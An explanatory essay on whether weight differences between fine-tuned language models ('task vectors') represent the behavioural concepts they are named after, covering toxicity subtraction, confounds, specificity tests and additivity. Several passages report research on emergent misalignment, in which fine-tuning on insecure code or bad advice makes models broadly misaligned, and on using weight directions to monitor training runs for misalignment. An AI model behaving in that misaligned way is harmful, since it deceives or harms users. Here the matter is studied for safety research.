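# When a Difference Between Model Weights Represents a Behavioural Concept

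## Weight differences and the concepts named after them

A task vector is the difference between a neural network's weights after a round of training and its weights before it. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues introduced the term in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) and showed that adding a task vector to a model's weights, or subtracting it, changes the model's behaviour fairly predictably. Researchers have since computed vectors for toxicity, harmlessness, personality, reasoning and evil, and many of them call the result that concept's direction in weight space. But adding or subtracting a vector can have the intended effect on behaviour even if the vector doesn't represent the concept it is named after.

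### Weights, training and vectors

A language model is a function that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its weights are the numbers inside that function that stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The smallest models of 2019 had about a hundred million weights, and models today can have many billions. Activations are the numbers the model computes while turning a particular input into an output, so they change with every input.

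Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the ones the trainer wants. For ordinary text prediction, the loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, so lower is better. A perplexity of 16 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens.

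Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The model that a fine-tuning run starts from is the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse, measured against a frozen copy of the starting model. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method in which a separate reward model scores the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can be used with any of these methods. It leaves each weight matrix fixed and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 change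 has 131,072 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

A model's weights, written in one long row, form a vector, and so does the difference between the weights of two models with the same architecture. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, which means the vectors point in nearly the same direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the cosine is zero, and the vectors are called orthogonal. For (3, 4) and (−3, −4), which point in opposite directions, it is −1. Two random vectors are seldom orthogonal in two dimensions, but in a hundred million dimensions they are usually close to it, with a cosine typically about 0.0001 away from zero.

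### Task arithmetic

Let θ0 stand for the weights of the base model and θ_ft for the weights after fine-tuning. The task vector is

τ = θ_ft − θ0

and a user applies it to a model with weights θ by computing

θ_new = θ + ατ.

The user chooses the scale α, usually by trying several values on held-out data. Suppose a model had only three weights, (0.50, −0.20, 1.00), and fine-tuning moved them to (0.53, −0.20, 0.96). Then τ is (0.03, 0, −0.04). Adding ατ to the base weights gives the fine-tuned model when α = 1, the midpoint between the two models when α = 0.5, and (0.47, −0.20, 1.04) when α = −1. This last set of weights lies on the opposite side of the base model from the fine-tuned model, and the training run never produced it.

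Subtracting one model's weights from another's requires that both have the same architecture and, in practice, descend from the same checkpoint. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes. Networks trained from separate random starts settle on unrelated orderings, so arithmetic on their weights combines units that don't correspond. Models fine-tuned from one checkpoint inherit its ordering.

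Ilharco and colleagues first tested addition on CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels. They fine-tuned it separately on eight image tasks, including recognising digits, traffic signs and satellite photographs. A model with two task vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight vectors available, their best model kept 91.2%. Adding vectors works well only if each one leaves the model's behaviour on the other tasks' inputs unchanged, a property later work calls weight disentanglement.

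Subtracting the vector, called negation, cut the largest CLIP model's average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image benchmark used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%.

Analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D" use τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) to approximate the missing τ_D. For example, to tell favourable from unfavourable Yelp reviews with labels only for Amazon reviews, one starts with the vector for Amazon sentiment, adds the vector from plain text prediction on Yelp reviews, and subtracts the one from plain text prediction on Amazon reviews. With the mid-sized version of T5, a text-to-text language model, this gave 93.0% accuracy on Yelp, a small gain in the predicted direction over the 92.3% from fine-tuning on the Amazon labels alone. Fine-tuning on real Yelp labels gave 93.4%.

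### The toxicity experiment

Unlike those tasks, which have right answers, toxicity is a manner of writing, and later work on behaviour refers back to the experiment on it. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, for five passes through comments that scored above 0.8 for toxicity in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. They then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. To measure the effect, they had each model write a thousand texts from the prompt "I don't care if this is controversial" and scored them with an automatic classifier called Detoxify. They also measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a body of Wikipedia articles, to check that the edited model still handled ordinary prose.

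| Model | Toxic generations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | above 10 billion |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

The 57% in the second row shows that training had taught the model to write toxic text, so there was something to subtract. Toxic output was rare to begin with, and perhaps any disturbance of the weights would make it rarer. To test this, Ilharco and colleagues drew a random vector and rescaled it, layer by layer, to the size of the real task vector. It had no effect, which means that the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. This is a weak test, however, because a random direction in so large a space does not target any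 particular behaviour. A vector from almost any fine-tuning run would probably disturb the model's behaviour more.

Gradient ascent is the obvious alternative to subtraction. It trains the model to get worse at predicting toxic comments by raising its loss on them. This eliminated toxic output, but perplexity rose above ten billion, which means the model could no longer write. Gibberish seldom counts as toxic, so the table needs the perplexity column to show this failure. The last row compares subtraction with ordinary training on good examples, in this case comments with toxicity scores below 0.2. That training brought the toxic rate down to 1.8% and raised perplexity slightly more than the task vector did.

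The small rise in perplexity, from 16.4 to 16.9, is partly a product of how the experimenters chose α. They tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. The effect is also weaker in smaller models. The toxic share fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium, and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small, where the random vector gave 3.2%. The difference between 2.5% and 3.2% is seven texts in a thousand, which chance could easily produce.

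### From a task to a concept

Ilharco and colleagues define a task as "instantiated by a dataset and a loss function", the ones used for fine-tuning. By that definition, the vector in the toxicity experiment corresponds to next-token prediction on high-scoring comments from Civil Comments. The experimenters selected the comments for toxicity and used a classifier to judge toxicity in the output. The subtraction performed between those two steps is the same whatever the comments have in common.

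To predict such comments well, a model has to learn insults. It probably also has to learn the length and rhythm of an online comment, the subjects people quarrel about, their spelling and their habit of addressing one another. Ilharco and colleagues write that task vectors "encode the information necessary to do well on a given task", which here includes all of these features.

So the experiment supports the claim that reversing the change this training run made to GPT-2 Large lowers the rate of toxic text, as measured by one classifier. Saying that the vector represents toxicity itself, wherever and however it appears, is a stronger claim. A direct test of the difference would have been to subtract a vector from fine-tuning on the non-toxic comments in the same way, but the experiment used those comments only as something to train towards. If subtracting that vector had also lowered toxicity,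 part of the effect would have come from moving away from comment-like text of any sort.

The founding work offers one piece of evidence that the vectors carry meaning. Ilharco and colleagues compared the eight image-task vectors by cosine similarity and found most pairs close to orthogonal, which they suggest is why the vectors add with so little interference. Near-orthogonality alone is weak evidence of meaning because it is so common in high dimensions. But the vectors for two digit datasets and for traffic signs, which often carry digits, were more similar to one another than the rest were, and so were the vectors for two sets of satellite images. Related tasks therefore produced similar vectors, but they also used similar-looking images, and cosine similarity cannot show whether the resemblance comes from a shared skill or from the similar images.

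### Vectors with the names of concepts

Later papers have often chosen names that imply the stronger reading. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes the larger GPT-2 XL on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and calls the difference from the base model a "toxicity-specific direction". The 2022 vector has nearly the same name, though it was made with a different kind of data.

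Their method happens to give a view of what such a vector contains. They generate text x that the base model finds more probable than the toxic model does, and score it by

s(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_toxic(x) ≈ −τ · ∇log p_base(x),

where ∇log p_base(x) is the change of weights that would make the text more probable. To a first approximation, then, text with a high score is text that would push the weights along −τ if one trained on it. Lu and colleagues report that this text has less politically biased content, and they take this as a clue to what detoxification requires. Another reading is that the hate speech had a political slant, the vector picked it up along with the abuse, and the name mentions only the abuse.

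In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 dialogues for each of ten conditions, high and low on each of the Big Five personality traits, and subtracted the base weights to get a vector for each condition. As they scaled up the vectors they added to a model, its scores on a personality questionnaire rose, with correlations above 0.9. The vectors also worked in a role-playing model, a Korean model and a model that reads images. Sun, Baek and Kim infer from this that the vectors "encode generalizable representations of personality". Transfer is better evidence than one benchmark in one model, but it is limited evidence for so broad a claim, because the receiving models all descended from the same Llama checkpoint as the vectors, and the vectors all came from a single collection of dialogues.

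*Reasoning Vectors* (2025) makes the strongest claim, concluding that "reasoning is a task vector". Its vector is the difference between the weights of a model after reinforcement learning and those of its counterpart after SFT. Adding this vector improved scores in grade-school mathematics by 4.9% and in logical deduction by 12.3%. However, the 2022 definition says a task consists of a dataset and a loss function, so reasoning does not qualify as a task under it.

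A different construction tries to earn the name by design. Instead of comparing a trained model with its base, one can train a model towards a behaviour, train another copy towards the opposite, and subtract the second from the first. The result is a contrastive weight difference, θ+ − θ−. If both runs start from θ0, the base weights drop out:

θ+ − θ− = (θ0 + τ+) − (θ0 + τ−) = τ+ − τ−.

Subtracting one run's weights from the other's cancels any changes the two runs share. In *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) built their "helpful" and "harmless" vectors this way, running DPO once on a set of answer pairs and once on the same pairs with the labels swapped. They write that the difference "isolates the direction of parameter changes associated with a specific preference". In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*,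 Wang, Zhou and colleagues likewise compare models trained on contrasting writing styles and refer to "style-specific representations".

The name is better justified here than for a plain task vector, because the general style of the dataset may cancel out. But swapping the labels reverses every difference between the preferred and rejected answers. If the more helpful answers also tend to be longer, length is reversed too, so its effect remains in the weight difference named "helpfulness".

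Measuring more than the named behaviour can show what else a weight difference contains. Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, repeated the toxicity experiment on LLaMA-2-7B with data from two toxicity benchmarks, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen. Subtracting the plain task vector cut toxicity from 51.4 to 17.3 on RealToxicityPrompts but only from 79.1 to 73.1 on ToxiGen, and the average over four tests of knowledge, reasoning and language fell from 35.9 to 31.5. Damirchi and colleagues attribute the small change on ToxiGen and the lower average to components that the toxic vector shares with vectors from unrelated fine-tuning, on material such as physics books and instructions. When they removed those components before subtracting the vector, ToxiGen toxicity dropped to 32.1 and the average stayed above 34. This suggests that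 much of the original "toxic" vector had little to do with toxicity.

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, describe task vectors in general as "semantically meaningful directions in weight space". They tested vectors made by ordinary fine-tuning for three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Adding the evil vector to Llama 3.1 raised its evil score from 0 to 95.62 out of 100. It also lowered the model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 77.10% to 59.97%, although being bad at mathematics is not part of the concept of evil. In Qwen 2.5, another open model, accuracy fell much less, from 78.54% to 74.30%, so the side effect depends on the model as well as the trait.

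Perin and colleagues also make weight edits without fine-tuning. They average a model's activations over responses that show a trait, subtract the average over responses that do not, and convert the result into a change of weights. They then subtract this edit from the model's weights and prompt the model to misbehave. In Qwen 2.5, the edit for evil lowered the evil score from 69.85 to 0.17, and the edit for hallucination lowered the same score to 0.02.

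## What it would mean for a weight vector to represent a concept

Researchers who say that a weight difference represents a concept usually mean more than that it lowers the concept's score. By that standard, the edit that Perin and colleagues made for hallucination in Qwen 2.5 would represent evil better than their edit for evil, because it lowered the evil score slightly further. But researchers seldom say which of several stronger claims they mean, and a vector can satisfy one without satisfying another. They may mean that adding the vector to a model causes the behaviour, or that it changes that behaviour and leaves others alone, which is specificity. They may mean that training on other data, from another random seed or with another objective produces much the same vector, or that the vector's effect carries over to situations unlike the training data. They may also mean that one can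 estimate how much of the concept another weight change contains by measuring how far that change points along the vector.

### A model with two features

Two inputs and two weights are enough to show this. Let the input "harm" be 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and let "list" be 1 if the answer is a numbered list and 0 if it is prose. The model's score for an answer is

f(x) = w₁ · harm + w₂ · list

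and both weights start at zero. Suppose that every harmful answer in the training data happens to be a numbered list. Every example is then x = (1, 1), with a target score of 1.

Training lowers the loss ½(f(x) − 1)², whose gradient is (f(x) − 1) · x. Both entries of x are 1, so gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step. With a step size of 0.25, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.25, 0.25), then to (0.375, 0.375) and (0.4375, 0.4375). They converge to (0.5, 0.5), where the score on the training example is 1 and the gradient is zero. Since the base weights were zero, the task vector τ is also (0.5, 0.5).

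| Answer | Input | Score after training | Score of a pure harm detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful list | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful prose | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harmless list | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmless prose | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The model fits its training data perfectly but gives harmful prose and harmless lists the same score. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data equally well, including (1, 0), which responds only to harm, and (0, 1), which responds only to lists. Gradient descent from zero finds the shortest such pair, (0.5, 0.5), which weights the two features equally. These weights don't show which feature was intended, so the name "harm vector" would come entirely from the person who collected the examples.

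The list format is a confound here because it varies with the intended concept and may explain the result instead. Adding harmless lists with a target of 0 would force the weights to (1, 0), but real text has far more features than anyone can balance. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) documents language models that learned similar accidental patterns. In one case, training examples that rejected false facts led a model to reject true ones too, and adding examples that accepted true facts reduced the error. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that the effects of harmful fine-tuning spread beyond its subject for a similar reason, because models need diverse and separable examples to learn when not to generalise.

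### Five claims and their tests

| Claim about the vector | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the behaviour | Adding it raises the behaviour, and vectors of similar size from unrelated training runs do not | Unrelated training runs have as large an effect |
| It is specific | Other behaviours stay level while the named one moves | Other behaviours move almost as much |
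| It recurs | Different data, seeds and objectives for the same concept yield similar vectors | Similarity follows a shared format or method, whatever the concept |
| It generalises | The effect holds for topics and formats absent from training | The effect fades as inputs become less like the training data |
| It works as a gauge | Weight changes that add the behaviour score higher than changes that do not | Harmless weight changes score as high |

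Causation is usually the easiest claim to establish. In the two-feature model, adding τ to the base weights raises the score of a harmful list from 0 to 1. It also raises the score of a harmless list by half as much, so τ causes the behaviour but is not specific to it.

Almost any training changes some behaviour in a large model, so a causal claim needs a control that accounts for this. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to try to raise 24 traits, one at a time, including cooperation, narcissism and power-seeking. They also fine-tuned the same models on datasets built the same way but designed to teach no particular trait. These neutral runs still shifted the traits. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, scored lower on caring about the user. The shifts were far smaller than those from training on the trait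 itself, but about half the size of the usual side effects. Neutral fine-tuning is a better baseline than the random vector in the 2022 toxicity experiment because it shows how much of an effect comes from fine-tuning itself.

The same study gives a rough idea of how specific such changes are. Across 237 runs, which included prompting as well as training, the other traits changed on average about a quarter as much as the target trait. Some side effects were much larger and unwelcome. For example, supervised fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations on the study's scale, averaged over the three models.

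Specificity also depends on the scale α, so a vector can be specific at some scales and not at others. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), which moves task vectors between different image models, counts a subtraction as selective when accuracy on the removed task falls much faster than accuracy on control tasks. Subtraction at half strength lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task, and by 1.0 and 1.7 points on the control benchmarks CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At full strength, the drops were 35.2, 4.5 and 6.7 points. Going from half to full strength therefore lowered target accuracy by only 12.2 more points, while lowering control accuracy by a further 3.5 and 5.0. Beyond full strength, all three accuracies fell together as the edit damaged the model as a whole.

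Harding (2023) sets a stricter requirement in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosophical account of when a model uses the information that its activations carry about a property, such as whether a noun is singular. Her test relies on probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from activations. An experimenter must change the activations so that every successful probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for all other properties keep giving the same predictions. If the model then performs worse, it was using the information. Without the second condition, which Harding calls the control condition, an experimenter might damage the model's parse of the sentence and wrongly conclude that the model relied on the noun's number. She accepts that experiments can only approximate the control condition, because it covers all other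 properties. Researchers can likewise show that a weight vector is specific only relative to the behaviours they measured, so the claim is weak if they measured few.

The strength of recurrence as evidence depends largely on what changes between the runs. The two-feature model arrives at (0.5, 0.5) every time it trains on harmful lists. The confound recurs as reliably as the concept, so agreement between random seeds would not show which of the two the vector represents. Replicating with different data is more informative. If all the harmful answers were prose, the vector would be (1, 0), and its cosine similarity with the original would drop to 0.71.

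Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Li and colleagues fine-tuned models on several such datasets and extracted a "misalignment direction" from each model's activations. In the open model Olmo, the directions from bad medical advice and bad financial advice had a cosine of 0.77, while those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. The clearest case comes from Qwen, where the direction from bad medical advice had a cosine of 0.80 with the direction from a dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same preferences as code, the cosine fell to −0.12.

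Removing the insecure-code direction from the activations of the Olmo model trained on medical advice increased its misalignment, while removing the model's own direction reduced it. Weight differences might agree better across datasets than these activation directions do, but a shared format is a property of the data, so it can affect both.

Changing the training method can matter as much, even when the data stay the same. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. After training with LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after training that updated all the weights. The two runs gave two task vectors for the same dataset, but only one caused much misalignment. Hunter and colleagues found that side effects also depend on the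 training objective. The side effects of supervised fine-tuning in one model correlated at 0.71 with those in other models, but only at 0.42 with the side effects of reinforcement learning for the same traits.

A vector generalises if it produces the same behaviour in new situations, which is separate from whether it is specific. The evidence for generalisation is mixed. Li and colleagues took 822 prompts from real conversations and used the base model's activations to measure how far each lay from the centre of the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the model gave more evil answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. A fine-tuned model is the base model plus its task vector at α = 1, so the vector has a broad effect that weakens with distance from the training data.

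Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found a weight change that generalises much better. They set to zero the weights that help a model produce harmful answers, except those that also matter for ordinary tasks. This amounts to adding a vector whose entries are the negatives of the zeroed weights. The change affected only 0.0005% to 0.001% of the parameters but sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that stop a model from refusing. Zeroing the next-ranked weights or random weights of matching size did not have the same effect. Weights they identified from malware requests also mattered for hate speech and instructions for physical harm, although they had excluded requests that combined the two categories being compared.

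This is the best evidence so far that a change in weights can correspond to a concept as broad as harmful output. The effect is largely specific to that concept, although the edited models also refused harmless requests for financial advice more often. Orgad and colleagues caution that they have shown only that the weights are necessary, not that they are sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights doesn't work at all.

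The claim that a vector works as a gauge is the most demanding, and it can fail even when the causal claim is certain. For example, suppose one further run of the two-feature model teaches it only about harm and changes its weights by (1, 0), while another teaches it only about lists and changes them by (0, 1). Both changes have a cosine of 0.71 with τ, so a researcher who used τ to detect harmful training would flag both runs equally.

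Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how strongly Qwen2.5-14B preferred misaligned answers to aligned ones and computed the gradient of that preference with respect to the weights. A sufficiently small step along this gradient increases the preference faster than a step of the same length in any other direction, so the causal claim is true by definition for small steps. To test the gradient as a measure of misalignment, he compared it with the first training step on various datasets. The cosine was 0.0192 for insecure code, 0.0233 for harmless chat, and 0.0316 for insecure code whose answers no longer matched their prompts, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. The complete weight changes of three misaligned models pointed along the gradient less than the first step on harmless chat did, so any threshold low enough to flag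 those models would also have flagged the chat.

The gradient did better on closely matched data. When Nadaf compared insecure code with the same code presented as teaching material, the insecure version pointed further along the gradient for 69% of the test questions. A measure like this may therefore work for datasets that differ in one respect but not for those that differ in many.

### A weight difference is a change to a function

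All of these tests look at what a model does, because the numbers in a weight difference have no meaning by themselves. They describe a change to a function. For an input x, the change is

f(x; θ0 + ατ) − f(x; θ0)

which depends on the base model, the scale and the input as well as on τ. If the two-feature model had started at (0, 1), it would already have given harmful lists a score of 1. Its error would have been zero from the outset, and the same dataset would have produced the task vector (0, 0).

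A weight difference can even have no effect on a network's output. Suppose an artificial neuron has incoming weight u, outgoing weight v and output v · ReLU(ux), where ReLU returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. For any positive number c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying u by c and dividing v by c leaves the output unchanged. For example, neurons with weights (2, 3) and (4, 1.5) both compute 6 · ReLU(x), so their outputs match on every input. Yet their weights differ by (2, −1.5), a vector of length 2.5, which is large relative to the original weights.

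The same vector does have an effect at other scales. Adding α times the vector to (2, 3) gives the weights (2 + 2α, 3 − 1.5α), and for α of −1 or more the unit computes

(6 + 3α − 3α²) · ReLU(x).

At α = 1 the factor is 6, as before. At α = 0.5 it is 6.75. At α = −1 it is zero, so subtracting the vector switches the unit off, even though adding it left the output unchanged. Adding the vector to a different unit, with weights (1, 1), changes ReLU(x) into −1.5 · ReLU(x), reversing the sign of the output. If x is negative, none of these changes affects the output, because every unit with a positive incoming weight returns zero.

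*The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines a symmetry as a transformation φ of the weights for which f(x; θ) = f(x; φ(θ)) for every x and every θ. Examples include rescaling weights and reordering hidden units. Because different weights can compute the same function, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes the space of weights as "an imperfect proxy" for the space of functions. Removing this ambiguity by converting all weights to a standard form would require a full list of the symmetries. Gegenfurtner and Grillo (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, obtained such a list only for typical weights in one kind of three-layer network. Most current language models replace plain ReLU with gated units, which multiply two signals together. These units also have a rescaling symmetry, since multiplying the ungated signal by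 a nonzero constant and dividing the outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged.

Moving a model's weights in some directions leaves its function unchanged, but real task vectors need not consist largely of such movement. The loss is flat along these directions, so neither the gradient nor a plain gradient descent step has a component in them. Optimisers that adjust the step for each weight separately can still drift that way, as can training that shrinks all weights towards zero. Because of these symmetries, the length of a weight difference and its cosine with another are facts about weights, and anyone drawing conclusions about behaviour from them has to check the behaviour too.

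Harding makes a related point about activations: "individual messages are only informative relative to a decoding scheme". In her account, a pattern of activations across many inputs represents a property, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent that property, for instance by marking a noun as a verb. A task vector is the same for every input, so it cannot be right about one sentence and wrong about another. On her account, it would therefore be more accurate to say that a task vector changes how a model represents or uses a concept than to say that the vector represents it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the requirement of misrepresentation and objects to tying representation to a particular task, but it keeps almost the same condition on information.

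### Harmfulness, harmful output and refusal

A vector could pass every behavioural test and still be labelled with the wrong concept. Safety researchers often use "harm" for three different things: harmfulness, a property of content that a model may or may not judge correctly; harmful output, which is behaviour; and refusal, a policy about which requests to decline. A model can judge a request harmful and answer it anyway, or refuse a request it judges harmless. It can also fail to produce harmful output because it knows too little chemistry, without making any judgement or refusing.

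Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, found evidence that language models represent the judgement that a request is harmful separately from refusal. They extracted a harmfulness direction from activations at the end of the user's instruction, and a refusal direction from activations at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the instruction. Adding either direction to the activations while the model ran, which is called steering, made it refuse harmless requests, so they could not distinguish the two directions by refusal rate alone.

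To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "No" or "Certainly". For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a typical way to begin a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". In a discussion of the work, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal, and the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may only make the model produce words that refusals usually contain. The name "refusal direction" may therefore be too strong as well.

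This matters for weight differences because fine-tuning can change the policy without changing the judgement. According to the abstract of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, training a model to accept harmful instructions has little effect on its internal judgement of whether they are harmful. The task vector from such a run would greatly increase harmful output, but it would be a mistake to call it a harmfulness vector, because the training changed the model's willingness to comply. The weight changes made by Orgad and colleagues show a similar separation in the opposite direction. Their models lost much of their ability to write harmful answers but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

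A benchmark that counts harmful answers cannot show why a "harmless" vector like the one Liang and colleagues built lowers the count. The vector could improve the model's judgement, make it refuse more often, or damage its ability to write certain kinds of text. Telling these apart requires at least a test of whether the model can still classify requests, a count of how often it refuses harmless ones, and a test of what it writes when it cannot refuse. *HARC* (2026) puts the distinction to practical use by treating harmfulness and refusal as separable directions and fine-tuning models to couple them, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

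### Whether control is enough

Some researchers would regard most of these distinctions as unnecessary. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) requires only that adding an activation direction induces a behaviour and subtracting it suppresses that behaviour for the direction to correspond to the concept or behaviour. Song and Zheng take a similar view of weights, describing task vectors as "directional displacements in capability space". Anyone can apply this test, it doesn't depend on a theory of representation, and a developer who wants a model to write less toxic text may need nothing more.

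The weakness of the control standard is that success in one test may not predict the result of the next. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) examines methods that change a single fact in a model's weights. After an edit to make English the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, the models completed the sentence about her mother tongue with "English", as intended. But they also confidently gave "English" when the sentence was negated with "is not". The edit had strengthened a link between her name and the word "English". This met the standard of control, but someone who concluded that the models now contained the new fact would have predicted the wrong answer to the negated sentence.

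Control can also depend on when it is applied. Drake and Eberstadt trained a model on bad medical advice and found that removing a misalignment direction from its activations after training cut misaligned answers from 21% to 10%. When they instead steered the model away from misalignment during training, the rate rose from about 19% to 28%, and in a smaller model from about 24% to 50%. Steering with random directions did not raise the rate.

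An intervention may also work through a route that the model does not normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) demonstrated for activations in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for a favourable review and −1 for an unfavourable one, but later layers do not use it. The second is 0 for every ordinary review, but later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher takes an unfavourable review, (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the component from a favourable review, (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). Because the second number has changed, the output changes as if the review had become favourable. The researcher concludes that the diagonal direction represents sentiment, although the first number does not affect the output and the second did not vary with sentiment before the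 intervention.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that such an edit need not be unusually large, so checking its size will not expose the problem. It also cites Hase and colleagues, who found that the place where a fact appears to be stored was not necessarily the best place to edit it. This objection applies at least as strongly to weight changes, since they can create a pathway that the base model did not have.

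A defender of the control view can reasonably answer that control should mean reliable control, across new inputs and with few side effects, but this reintroduces specificity and generalisation as requirements. The remaining disagreement is about the mechanism by which the vector changes behaviour. An unusual mechanism may be acceptable to a developer who only wants to suppress an output, as long as it keeps working. It is a more serious problem for anyone who uses the vector to monitor other training runs, because those runs may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism, with a weight change that hardly points along the vector.

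## Additivity and weight disentanglement

A developer who adds a helpfulness vector and a harmlessness vector to the same model usually expects both effects, and expects halving the scale of the vectors to give about half of each. The weights add up exactly, but the model's output is a nonlinear function of the weights, so the changes in output need not add up. Additivity also doesn't guarantee independence, because even when the changes add up, one vector may still disturb the behaviour that the other was supposed to control.

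### The first-order expansion

Over a small enough range, a smooth curve is close to a straight line. Applied to a network's output on an input x, this gives

f(x; θ0 + ατ) ≈ f(x; θ0) + α τᵀ∇f(x; θ0).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ0) lists how fast the output changes as each weight of the base model changes, and τᵀ∇f(x; θ0) is the sum of the products of its entries with those of τ. If the approximation holds, doubling the scale doubles the effect, and subtracting a vector has exactly the opposite effect to adding it. The effects of two vectors also add up:

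f(x; θ0 + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ0) + α₁ τ₁ᵀ∇f(x; θ0) + α₂ τ₂ᵀ∇f(x; θ0).

These predictions are about the scores a model gives to labels or tokens on each input. Accuracy or the rate of toxic answers need not change in proportion to the scores, because a small change in scores can leave every answer unchanged or change many at once.

The artificial neuron with weights (2, 3) shows how the approximation fails. For a positive input x, its gradient is (3x, 2x), so the approximation predicts that adding α times the vector (2, −1.5) will give an output of (6 + 3α)x. The true output is (6 + 3α − 3α²)x. At α = 0.1, the predicted output is 6.3x and the true output is 6.27x. At α = 1, they are 9x and 6x. The error grows with the square of the scale, so a vector's effect can be almost linear at small scales but far from linear at full strength.

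The two-feature model has no such error, because its output is exactly linear in its weights. Suppose one run trains it on harmful prose and harmful lists, with a target score of 1, and produces the vector (1, 0). Another run trains it on harmless lists, also with a target of 1, and produces (0, 1). The two runs share no inputs, and their vectors are orthogonal. But when both vectors are added, a harmful list scores 2 instead of 1, because the second vector raises the score of every list.

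*Mastering Task Arithmetic* (Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues, 2025) derives the missing condition. When the expansion holds, adding the vector for task B leaves the model's outputs on task A unchanged only if τ_Bᵀ∇f(x; θ0) = 0 for the inputs x of task A. The gradient for a harmful list is (1, 1), and its dot product with (0, 1) is 1, so the condition fails. Ilharco and colleagues had suggested that their vectors added well because they were nearly orthogonal to each other. In the linear case, interference depends instead on whether each vector is orthogonal to the gradients on the other task's inputs.

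### The test of the linear explanation

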